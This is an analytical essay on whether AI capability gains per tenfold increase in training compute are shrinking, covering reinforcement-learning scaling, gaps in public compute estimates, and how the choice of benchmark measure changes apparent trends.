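| 10 to 100 | 110 to 200 | 1.8× | about 39 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,100 | 5.5× | about 14 |

The return to RL is the same in every row, but the gain per tenfold increase in total training compute starts very large and then falls sharply. Ord can therefore accept that progress sped up after 2024, and even that the frontier slope rose, and still expect a slowdown. Most of the evidence for rising gains comes from the years when RL used little compute.

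The July 2025 launch video for xAI's Grok 4 included a chart that Ord read as showing RL compute matching pre-training compute. The chart had no numbers, and in October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point. He estimated that developers had by then increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total cost by about a million.

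He estimates that RL compute would have to grow roughly a millionfold to deliver one more jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Earlier estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference to achieve the same gain, so the thousandfold increase in inference compute corresponds to a millionfold increase in RL compute. For Grok 4, that would require a million data centres the size of the 200,000-chip one that trained it.

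This conclusion depends on the conversion rates. With the RL method that Epoch AI describes, which scales more steeply, the same jump would take a thousandfold increase in RL compute. That is still very expensive, but a thousand times less than Ord's figure. With either figure, the argument still holds that early increases in RL compute added little to the total cost of training.

### The cost of longer answers

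Ord thinks RL helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of much longer reasoning, around 30 times longer in one early example. Training is a one-off expense, but longer reasoning costs more each time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether costs have grown as fast as time horizons, and suspects they may be growing even faster. If so, some of the apparent progress comes from spending more per task.

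Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes this reading. Longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If a new model can handle tasks twice as long at twice the cost, its cost relative to a human worker has not changed, and developers could repeat the improvement without making the model more expensive than a person. Such gains become hard to sustain only when the model's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable in this sense, with exceptions such as some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The distinction is useful, but the post's graphs use invented data, so they don't show which kind of growth took place.

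Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks take more inference and that the first model to manage one may be expensive to run, but finds that the price then drops quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that prices generally fall five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Part of the fall may be an artefact of benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

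This is a good answer to the claim that high running costs will persist, but a weaker one to the claim that gains are shrinking. A model that does last year's work cheaply is little evidence of how much the next tenfold increase in training compute will add to capability.

### A theory of convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They ask what happens to the gap between a leading developer, whose budget grows every year, and a "meek" one that only ever has $1,000 to spend. Their model uses the scaling law with a floor:

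L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155)

Hardware gets 1.4 times better each year and algorithms get 2.8 times more efficient, which benefits both developers. The leading developer also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold annually, while the meek developer's grows a little under fourfold.

According to the formula, the leader's advantage in loss grows to a peak of about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. It shrinks because both models approach the same minimum loss of 1.7, and the leader, which nears it first, has little room left to improve.

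However, the result depends on measuring the gap in raw loss, which falls by less with each tenfold increase in compute even while the power law holds. Capability gains shrink only if capability follows those raw drops. Gundlach and colleagues support that link with an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Their fitted curve levels off at 80%, and no model in the dataset scores higher, so convergence near the top is partly built into the fit. They also acknowledge that small differences in loss can matter a lot. For instance, arithmetic makes up a tiny share of all text, but predicting it well requires learning its rules.

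The model also assumes that all AI systems learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. RL and training on AI-generated data break that assumption, because they can teach a system things that are not in the text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusions hold in that case, which is the one that matters most for AI systems since o1.

The real-world evidence in *Meek Models* is mixed. Models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens have been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when model size is used as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looks constant or even growing, and the paper calls that data inconclusive. The cheap models could be catching up because of cheaper ways to run models, which the paper says is probably part of the reason. *Meek Models* is best read as a careful account of what would follow if AI were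 still mainly about predicting human text.

### Ord's forecast so far

In early 2026, Ord said he expected some slowdown that year, though not necessarily much, and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again, since they had been able to afford a run of that size for GPT-4.5. He also expected higher spending on inference to keep raising scores on tests scored without regard to cost.

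There was no clear slowdown in 2026. The top ECI score rose at about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, slightly faster than the trend since September 2024. Its dip below the trend line in August was within the normal range. This is mild evidence against Ord, who had predicted only a little slowing by then and whose main forecast is for 2027 and later.

Even then, the result may be ambiguous. If scores keep rising in 2027, Ord could reasonably argue that developers are spending more on each answer. If the gains slow, a chip shortage could be the cause. A fair test would track the best score achievable at a fixed cost per task, and the compute developers used for pre-training and for RL.

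## The case that public data cannot tell, and what the data lack

Nobody outside the leading companies can run that test at present. Test scores for new models are easy to find, but developers rarely say how much compute went into training them, so outsiders cannot plot most new models on a graph of capability against compute. People who hold the third view think this leaves the dispute between the other two unsettled, because gains per tenfold increase may be steady, rising or shrinking.

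### The nearest thing to the missing graph

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots models' scores on two tests against estimates of their training compute. The figure of 12 points per tenfold increase on GPQA Diamond comes from this chart. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they mishandled the question format. On MATH Level 5, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter. The chart leaves out o1 and many other top models because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

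The results tables published with the chart lack compute figures for most model versions. Only 20 of the 48 versions listed for GPQA Diamond have one, and 12 of the 42 listed for MATH Level 5. Versions with downloadable weights are much more likely to have a figure. On the GPQA list, 17 of the 25 such versions do, compared with three of the 23 that users could reach only through a developer's own service. Those three figures, for GPT-4, Mistral Large and GLM-4, are all rough.

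The table also has no compute figures for the models with the top five GPQA scores. These are versions of o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they score from 56% to 70%. The highest-scoring model with a compute figure is Llama 3.1 405B, at 51%.

The slope estimated from the remaining data can depend heavily on one large, well-documented model. A least-squares line through the 14 listed models above 10²⁴ FLOP rises by only about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, and without Llama 3.1 405B it is almost flat. This doesn't refute the published slope of 12 points, because the tables stop at October 2024 and the chart includes newer models such as DeepSeek-R1.

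Uneven disclosure can also create false patterns. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noticed that the best open-weight models seemed to use about a tenth as much training compute as the best closed ones. Someone guessed in reply that this was mainly because so few closed models, especially recent ones, had compute figures.

### How the gap opened

In 2020, a graph like this was fairly easy to draw. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported benchmark results for eight models of different sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used those results to project how larger models would score. It related accuracy on 11 kinds of task to prediction error, then converted error into compute with the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. It gave both straight-line and S-shaped projections, because it is hard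 to tell from noisy data when an S-curve will bend until many points lie beyond the bend.

That graph became harder to update. Google published the size and token count of PaLM, but the figures for PaLM 2 came from a leak reported by CNBC. The compute figure for GPT-4 was an outside estimate by Epoch AI, and OpenAI reported scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the series.

By 2024, Epoch AI's note on GPT-4o's training compute began "Not known". A list restricted to models with known compute would have omitted notable ones such as Claude 3 and Sora, so Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* also included models without a compute figure if other evidence suggested their training compute exceeded 10²³ FLOP.

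Models also approach the maximum score on some benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 81% on MATH Level 5 in September 2024. At 17 points per tenfold increase, one more tenfold would have raised that to 98%. Researchers therefore need harder tests for new models, and they don't always run these on older or smaller ones. According to the same discussion of the ECI, Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier.

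Many new models therefore have scores but no compute figure, and many older models with a compute figure have no scores on the new tests. The ECI can make up for the missing scores but not for the missing compute figures.

### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two basic ways to estimate a model's total training compute when the developer doesn't report it. Researchers can count the operations using the model's design and data, or calculate the total from the chips used and the training time.

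The counting method explains the factor of six in the rule from Kaplan and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

**6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

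Meta published the same total, so there is little doubt in this case. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active ones.

The other method multiplies chip time by the chips' peak speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Llama 2 70B used 1,720,320 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumed 40% utilisation:

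**1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP**

Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³, which is only 9% higher. The methods differ more for Llama 3 70B, where counting gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ and chip time gives 9.8 × 10²⁴, so Epoch AI recorded a value in between.

A missing figure can be calculated from others that a developer discloses. NVIDIA did not say how long it trained Nemotron-4 340B, but it did report the amount of text in each training step and the time each step took. From these, Epoch AI calculated that the run would have lasted about 89 days. The resulting estimate of training compute, 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is close to the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it got by counting operations.

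The estimate for Mistral Large is much less certain. Epoch AI started from a newspaper report that the French company Mistral had spent less than €20 million on training. A social media post suggested a rental price of €1.90 per chip-hour. At that price, €20 million buys about 10.5 million hours, and at 30% utilisation the chips would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate would be a third higher at 40% utilisation, and a quarter lower if Mistral spent only €15 million.

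Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Its estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a more than fivefold range.

Epoch AI also attaches broad confidence labels to its estimates. "Confident" means accurate to within a factor of three, "Likely" within a factor of ten and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. These labels can overstate the uncertainty of a particular estimate. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, and a factor of 30 in either direction would range from less compute than Llama 2 70B used to more than any publicly known training run. Epoch AI's specific interval for GPT-4 is far narrower.

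In its list of very large models, Epoch AI estimates that the January 2024 version of GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and labels the estimate "High-precision". In its notes on a later version, Epoch AI reaches the same total from a guess of 200 billion parameters, and says the figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

### Compute figures inferred from scores

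If details of the chips, data and budget are all missing, a researcher can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a new model, it finds the compute that each score implies and takes the median. In tests on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10²⁴. That was too high because the method assumes that higher scores come from more compute, and DeepSeek-V2 scored better than the curves predict for the compute it used.

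Such estimates can help a regulator who wants to know roughly how large a training run was, but they can't be used to measure the gain from compute, because they assume the relationship being tested. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the compute and its scores rise by only half as much as the curves predict. The method would underestimate the compute used and put the model back on the curve, hiding the shortfall that would have been evidence of shrinking gains.

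GPT-4.5 is an example. Epoch AI inferred its training compute from its scores as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's, while OpenAI's remarks suggested roughly ten times. The discrepancy could be ordinary error in the method, or it could mean that GPT-4.5 gained less from its compute than older models did. Plotting the inferred value rules out the second explanation without testing it.

A model's performance can also affect its compute estimate in less obvious ways. Inflection said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the reported total for the older Inflection-2, partly because Inflection-2.5 scored better.

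Epoch AI says that anyone studying how benchmark scores vary with training compute should exclude compute estimates derived from those scores. Its database records how each estimate was made, so users can filter these out. Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores depend partly on inference compute.

Combining estimates from different methods can even put models in the wrong order. The data behind Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 acceleration list GPT-5's estimated training compute as 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the inferred figure for GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the two models in the opposite order.

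### What the public datasets contain

The largest collection is Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of machine learning systems going back to 1950, with more than 3,700 entries by November 2026. Epoch AI searches for new releases every week and aims to add major models within two weeks. The interactive graph shows only models with a value to plot, so readers can't see how many are missing. The downloadable file is updated daily, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), but this doesn't help when a developer has published nothing.

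Epoch AI offers benchmark results as a separate download, and anyone can match them to the compute figures by model. Ready-made graphs and lists are older or less complete.

| Public resource | What it contains | Number of models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-against-compute chart | Scores and compute | GPQA Diamond: 20 of 48 versions have compute; MATH Level 5: 12 of 42 | October 2024 in the tables; early 2025 in the commentary |
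| AI Models database | Compute, size and training data | Over 3,700, many without a compute figure | Updated daily |
| List of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute | 33, of which 25 have a figure | Mid-2025, as of November 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores | 179 in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues | November 2026 |
| LessWrong extrapolations | Scores and compute | GPT-3's eight sizes, then PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | GPT-4 (2023) |

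The 809-model dataset of Mertens and colleagues has both scores and compute, but it ends in March 2025.

Even the 25 figures on the list of large models vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI rates nine as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and two as speculative. One of the nine high-precision figures is a preliminary estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI lists as still in training. The eight models with no figure include o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI thinks, based on their performance and the amount of hardware their developers have, that these passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

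### Which recent models have an estimate

Some important models from 2025 do have public estimates, though few rest on details from the developer.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware and company statements |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's largest known training run |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ (range 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶) | Company remarks about cost |
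| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (probable range 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶) | Comparison with other models |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (range 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶) | Outside estimate |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure; probably above 10²⁵ | Performance and developer's hardware |

The public data are worse for 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives ECI scores from September 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (166), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162), but none of the three appears on the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

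The one clue to GPT-6 Astra's training compute comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said that 100,000 of the company's chips trained the model, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Calculating the total compute would also require the type of chip and the length of the run. If the chips were H100s, the type assumed for Mistral Large, and ran at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month and 6 × 10²⁶ in six months. Faster chips would raise both figures.

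In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It also reported that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Either companies had not trained anything that large, or they had and outsiders didn't know its size. The two possibilities imply very different gains per tenfold increase in compute.

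OpenAI's models show how much this matters. GPT-5 scored about 25 ECI points more than GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra scored 16 more than GPT-5. Suppose, for illustration, that Astra used 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two rows below differ only in GPT-5's compute, which is set at its central estimate in the first row and at the top of its published range in the second.

| Compute used for GPT-5 (FLOP) | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (points per tenfold) | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (points per tenfold) |
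|---|---|---|
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About 50 | 16 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | About 26 | About 31 |

The gain across OpenAI's leading models falls by two-thirds in the first row and rises slightly in the second. Both rows use the same test scores, and both values for GPT-5 are consistent with public information.

### What outsiders can still infer

One can estimate the missing figures by assuming that compute kept growing at its usual rate, an approach that has worked before. Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and projected fourfold growth each year, which gave 1 × 10²⁵ by the release of GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra. The separate estimates for those models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, so both projections were within a factor of about two.

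A graph made this way estimates compute from the date. If developers stopped scaling up and yearly progress slowed, the graph would make it look as if gains from compute were shrinking. The growth rate for a single company is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for OpenAI's top models grew fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of threefold to tenfold. Over two years, that range implies a ninefold to hundredfold increase, so the calculated gain per tenfold could differ by a factor of two.

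Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers have. A developer's total capacity limits the size of its training runs, but it doesn't show how much went into any one model, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

A lab's total compute can grow while its final training run shrinks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but thinks the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

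Public data can still settle some questions about the frontier, even when they give only rough limits. Spending data, for example, are good enough to show that the frontier slope very probably rose after 2024.

The argument that public data cannot tell is much stronger for the fixed-method slope. The Llama models give a direct estimate of that slope, but the largest Llama 3.1 model used only about a thirteenth of Grok 4's estimated compute. The Llama results can't show whether gains shrink at larger scales or with the training methods used for the newest models.

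### What disclosure rules require

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI. Crossing the threshold establishes only a minimum for a model's compute, which is of little use on a graph where leading models may differ by a factor of ten or more. Even that minimum can be hard for outsiders to establish. Besides 33 models that likely crossed the threshold, Epoch AI found 22 that it thought fell below it but could not confidently rule out.

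As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training, with an exemption for some open-source models. Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. The public summary that the Act requires covers the content used for training, not the compute, so regulators can obtain compute figures that independent researchers still have to estimate.

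## How the choice of capability measure changes the answer

The choice of capability measure alone can make gains per tenfold increase in compute appear to slow down, hold steady or speed up for the same models. Researchers would have to make this choice even if developers published all their compute figures.

The table below shows four hypothetical models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. Model A has GPT-4's estimated capability, and each later model is 0.39 units more capable, the average gain Ho and colleagues found for a tenfold increase in compute. Their formulas convert capability (C) into a WinoGrande score and a time horizon of e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes.

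| Model | Compute | Capability (C) | WinoGrande score | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1× | 1.60 | 83.2% | 125 | 4 minutes |
| B | 10× | 1.99 | 88.0% | 134 | 16 minutes |
| C | 100× | 2.38 | 91.5% | 144 | 67 minutes |
| D | 1,000× | 2.77 | 94.1% | 153 | 282 minutes |

Whether capability gains per tenfold increase in training compute are slowing depends on the measure. On WinoGrande, the gain shrinks from 4.8 points to 3.5 and then 2.6. On the ECI, it stays at about 9 points. The gain in time horizon grows from 12 minutes to 51 and then 215.

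The time horizon column depends on the fit between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, which had an R² of 0.85. Log-odds on GPQA Diamond gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Because the fit is linear in the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line on the ECI is an exponential curve in minutes. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calls the two graphs "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". The good fit doesn't show which graph is closer to capability itself.

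### Ceilings and log-odds

Percentage scores are the easiest to misread because they cannot exceed 100%. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro. That would raise a score of 50% by about 19 percentage points, a score of 80% by 10 points, and a score of 95% by only 3. In the last case, though, the error rate would fall by more than half, from 5% to 2.3%.

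The distortion is reversed at the bottom of the scale. If models started at 9% and gained exactly 0.79 in log-odds with every tenfold increase in compute, they would score about 17%, 31%, 50%, 69%, 83% and 91%. The gain per step would grow from under 9 percentage points to 19, then shrink to under 9 again. An analyst would see acceleration in the first half of the series and a slowdown in the second.

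Log-odds remove this distortion only if the true ceiling is 100%. Many benchmarks contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, so even a perfect model might score only 95%. Suppose a model improves from 90% to 94%. With a ceiling of 100%, its log-odds rise by 0.55. With a ceiling of 95%, they rise by 1.65, because the model has gone from missing five attainable points to missing one. Nobody can reliably measure gains near the ceiling without knowing how many questions are faulty, and a harder test is usually the better solution.

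### A wall built into the curve

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) plots MMLU-Pro scores against compute and concludes that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason and learn as broadly as people). Shukla first fitted a polynomial to the scores but dropped it because it described existing models without giving a scaling rule. The final version is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling near 95%, anchored on Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, whose compute Shukla puts at about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP respectively.

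The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla uses as a stand-in for AGI, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Its slope there is about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. The slope falls to about 3 points at 10²⁶ FLOP and to less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

The gain would have fallen whatever the models did. For a simple S-curve with ceiling L, the slope at score p is

**gain per tenfold = k · p · (1 − p/L)**

where k sets the steepness. As p approaches L, the last factor goes to zero for any value of k. With a ceiling of 95%, a model at 90% is already improving at only a fifth of the curve's maximum rate, and a model at 94% at about a twenty-fourth. The two anchors are just enough to fix the curve's position and steepness, with no third point left over to check whether scores really bend as the curve predicts.

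Shukla tried several other families of curve and considered the result robust because they agreed closely at high compute. But the ones named in the paper (Gompertz, Richards and Morgan-Mercer-Flodin) also level off at a ceiling, so fitting them always implies that gains eventually disappear.

Measured in log-odds, Shukla's curve shows faster than average progress even where it appears to level off. It rises from 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP to 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵, a gain of 0.75 in log-odds over 0.75 orders of magnitude of compute. That is a rate of 1.0 per tenfold increase, compared with the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

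The paper's figures also conflict with each other and with Epoch AI's. If the gain starts at 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at a score of 90% and then shrinks 3.6-fold with each further tenfold, as Shukla reports, the remaining gains add up to about nine points, which would take the score to 99%, well past the supposed ceiling. Elsewhere the paper gives the gain as only 1–2 points per tenfold. Epoch AI's compute figures are six to ten times higher than the paper's for Llama 3 70B and about 15 times higher for Claude Opus 4, the model that Claude 4.1 updated. With the paper's compute figures, even a curve of the right shape would flatten at the wrong level of compute.

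The paper shows that MMLU-Pro has little room left to measure improvement. That is a good reason to stop using it to evaluate the best models, but it isn't evidence that those models have stopped improving.

### What an equal step means

Determining whether gains are shrinking requires comparing the sizes of two improvements. This requires an interval scale, on which a step of one unit always means the same amount, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Each measure's steps are equal in some sense, but never quite the sense people want.

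When capability is measured as a percentage score, each point represents the same number of extra correct answers, so its meaning depends on which questions the designer chose. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a 20-point jump on FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one missing skill that 60 rather similar problems all needed. The value of a point also varies between uses. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent may matter, while an AI that made scientific breakthroughs even occasionally would be transformative.

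On a **log-odds** scale, each step of a given size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since a lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning whether the players are beginners or masters. The scale suits chess because being good at chess and winning are nearly the same thing. It suits a maths test less well. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right has odds of 3:2, which are 2.25 times the 2:3 odds of someone who gets four right, but hardly anyone would conclude that the first person is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

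Equal steps on the ECI are equal distances along the capability axis of the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit on the original capability scale, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. A different curve would space the models differently, and the data provide little basis for choosing between the curves. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at the top and bottom, the fit was about as good (R² of 0.868, against 0.864).

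The choice of curve mainly changes the small gaps. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so replacing the scores with ranks leaves the overall picture much the same. Some of the larger gaps still look odd. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people were more impressed by the earlier jump. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later improvement less noticeable, or that sparse data had made the older scores unreliable. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* also describes ECI estimates from before 2023 as highly uncertain. Lewis argues that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions and so shouldn't be expected to match people's impressions.

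**Prediction error.** Whatever the starting loss, a fall of 0.1 raises the geometric average probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 10%. This constant unit makes loss the tidiest of these measures, but it measures only text prediction. Lewis compares it to vocabulary size in people. Words are easy to count, and people with larger vocabularies tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but going from 2,000 words to 3,000 is not the same improvement as going from 30,000 to 31,000.

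**Time horizon.** An equal step can mean the same number of extra minutes or the same number of doublings, depending on the axis. Minutes lead to strange results at the frontier. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, one version update would have been a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. (On the 80% horizon it would be about 40% as large, which is still hard to believe.)

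Doublings seem more sensible because the time people need for a task appears to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so a steady rise in ability would show up as repeated doublings. On METR's task set, every extra 6% of tasks a model completes corresponds to roughly one doubling of its horizon. But the number of minutes also depends on whose work is timed. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the outside testers on tasks taken from METR's code.

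*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is more favourable to time horizons because they estimate a quantity that exists outside the test, human working time. But time horizons are only loosely linked to useful work, even in software. As they rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies found effects of AI on software engineers' productivity ranging from a loss of 20% to a gain of about 20%, though these results have many caveats.

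METR (2026) is cautious about long horizons too. All the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve working with other people. METR doesn't think its tasks could determine whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need feedback from a manager to do a three-year project. It also says there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, in which case the measure must eventually grow faster than exponentially as models near the point where task length no longer matters. This is the reverse of the ceiling problem, in which a percentage score flattens as a model nears the top of the test.

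### Measuring against people

Redwood Research tries to express the gain in terms of human ability. Its estimate is that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, and also allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times faster. A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is. In a profession of two million people whose abilities follow a bell curve, successive steps look like this:

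| Standard deviations above the median | Approximate rank | Improvement in rank from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | n/a |
| 1 | 300,000 | 3× |
| 2 | 50,000 | 6× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 19× |
| 4 | 63 | 43× |

The estimate comes partly from exams with known human results. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a US college admissions test, by 1.2 on the LSAT, the law school admissions test, and by 1.9 on a calculus exam. Redwood Research thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. It also finds gains of about one standard deviation from OpenAI's o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, on competitive programming and on the AIME math contest. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1, but the tenfold gap between o1-preview and o1 is a guess.

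Two equal gains in a row are mild evidence of a steady trend, but they come from programming and contest mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Other comparisons give much larger figures. Redwood Research estimates a gain of two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, and up to six from the relationship between brain size and IQ in humans. It gives more weight to the language-model results than to these comparisons.

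This scale is easier to picture than ECI points, but it has the same weakness. Its steps are equal only because of the assumed bell curve, which is the same assumption psychologists make when they turn test results into IQ scores. Redwood Research also describes an alternative in which each tenfold increase improves an AI's rank 20-fold, for instance from 1,000th best to 50th. Progress cannot be steady on both scales, because each equal step in standard deviations in the table brings a larger improvement in rank than the one before.

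Redwood Research prefers to measure capabilities above the human range in standard deviations, because ranks seem to understate how far machines can go. For example, it thinks the best Go program anyone could build today would beat the best human player from a billion Earths. But it suspects that ranks may be better around the level of top professionals. The best language models are now at that level on many tasks, so it is unsettled which scale should be used to measure their progress.

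### Did the tests change in 2024?

Lewis also suggests that the acceleration since 2024, the main evidence for rising gains, may come partly from a change in the tests. Reasoning models appeared that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models are strongest.

Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have steeper slopes on average in the ECI formula, so the same difference in capability produces a bigger difference in score. Their average slope is about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks, or about twice without a step in the fitting procedure that pulls extreme values inwards. The formula is meant to correct for this difference in slope, but the correction relies on every benchmark having an S-curve of the same shape. If the newer benchmarks also give more weight to the particular strengths of reasoning models, the index could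 show part of that change in weighting as faster progress.

METR's measure may have a similar break between two kinds of task. About a quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the others are longer jobs that need many such actions in a row. If a model's success rate on a single action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a job with ten independent actions rises from about 35% to 60%. The best models' progress sped up at about the point where they had mastered the short tasks and further gains came from the long ones, so a steady improvement in skill could have produced the speed-up.

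One odd result supports this account. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits a single S-curve to short and long tasks. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

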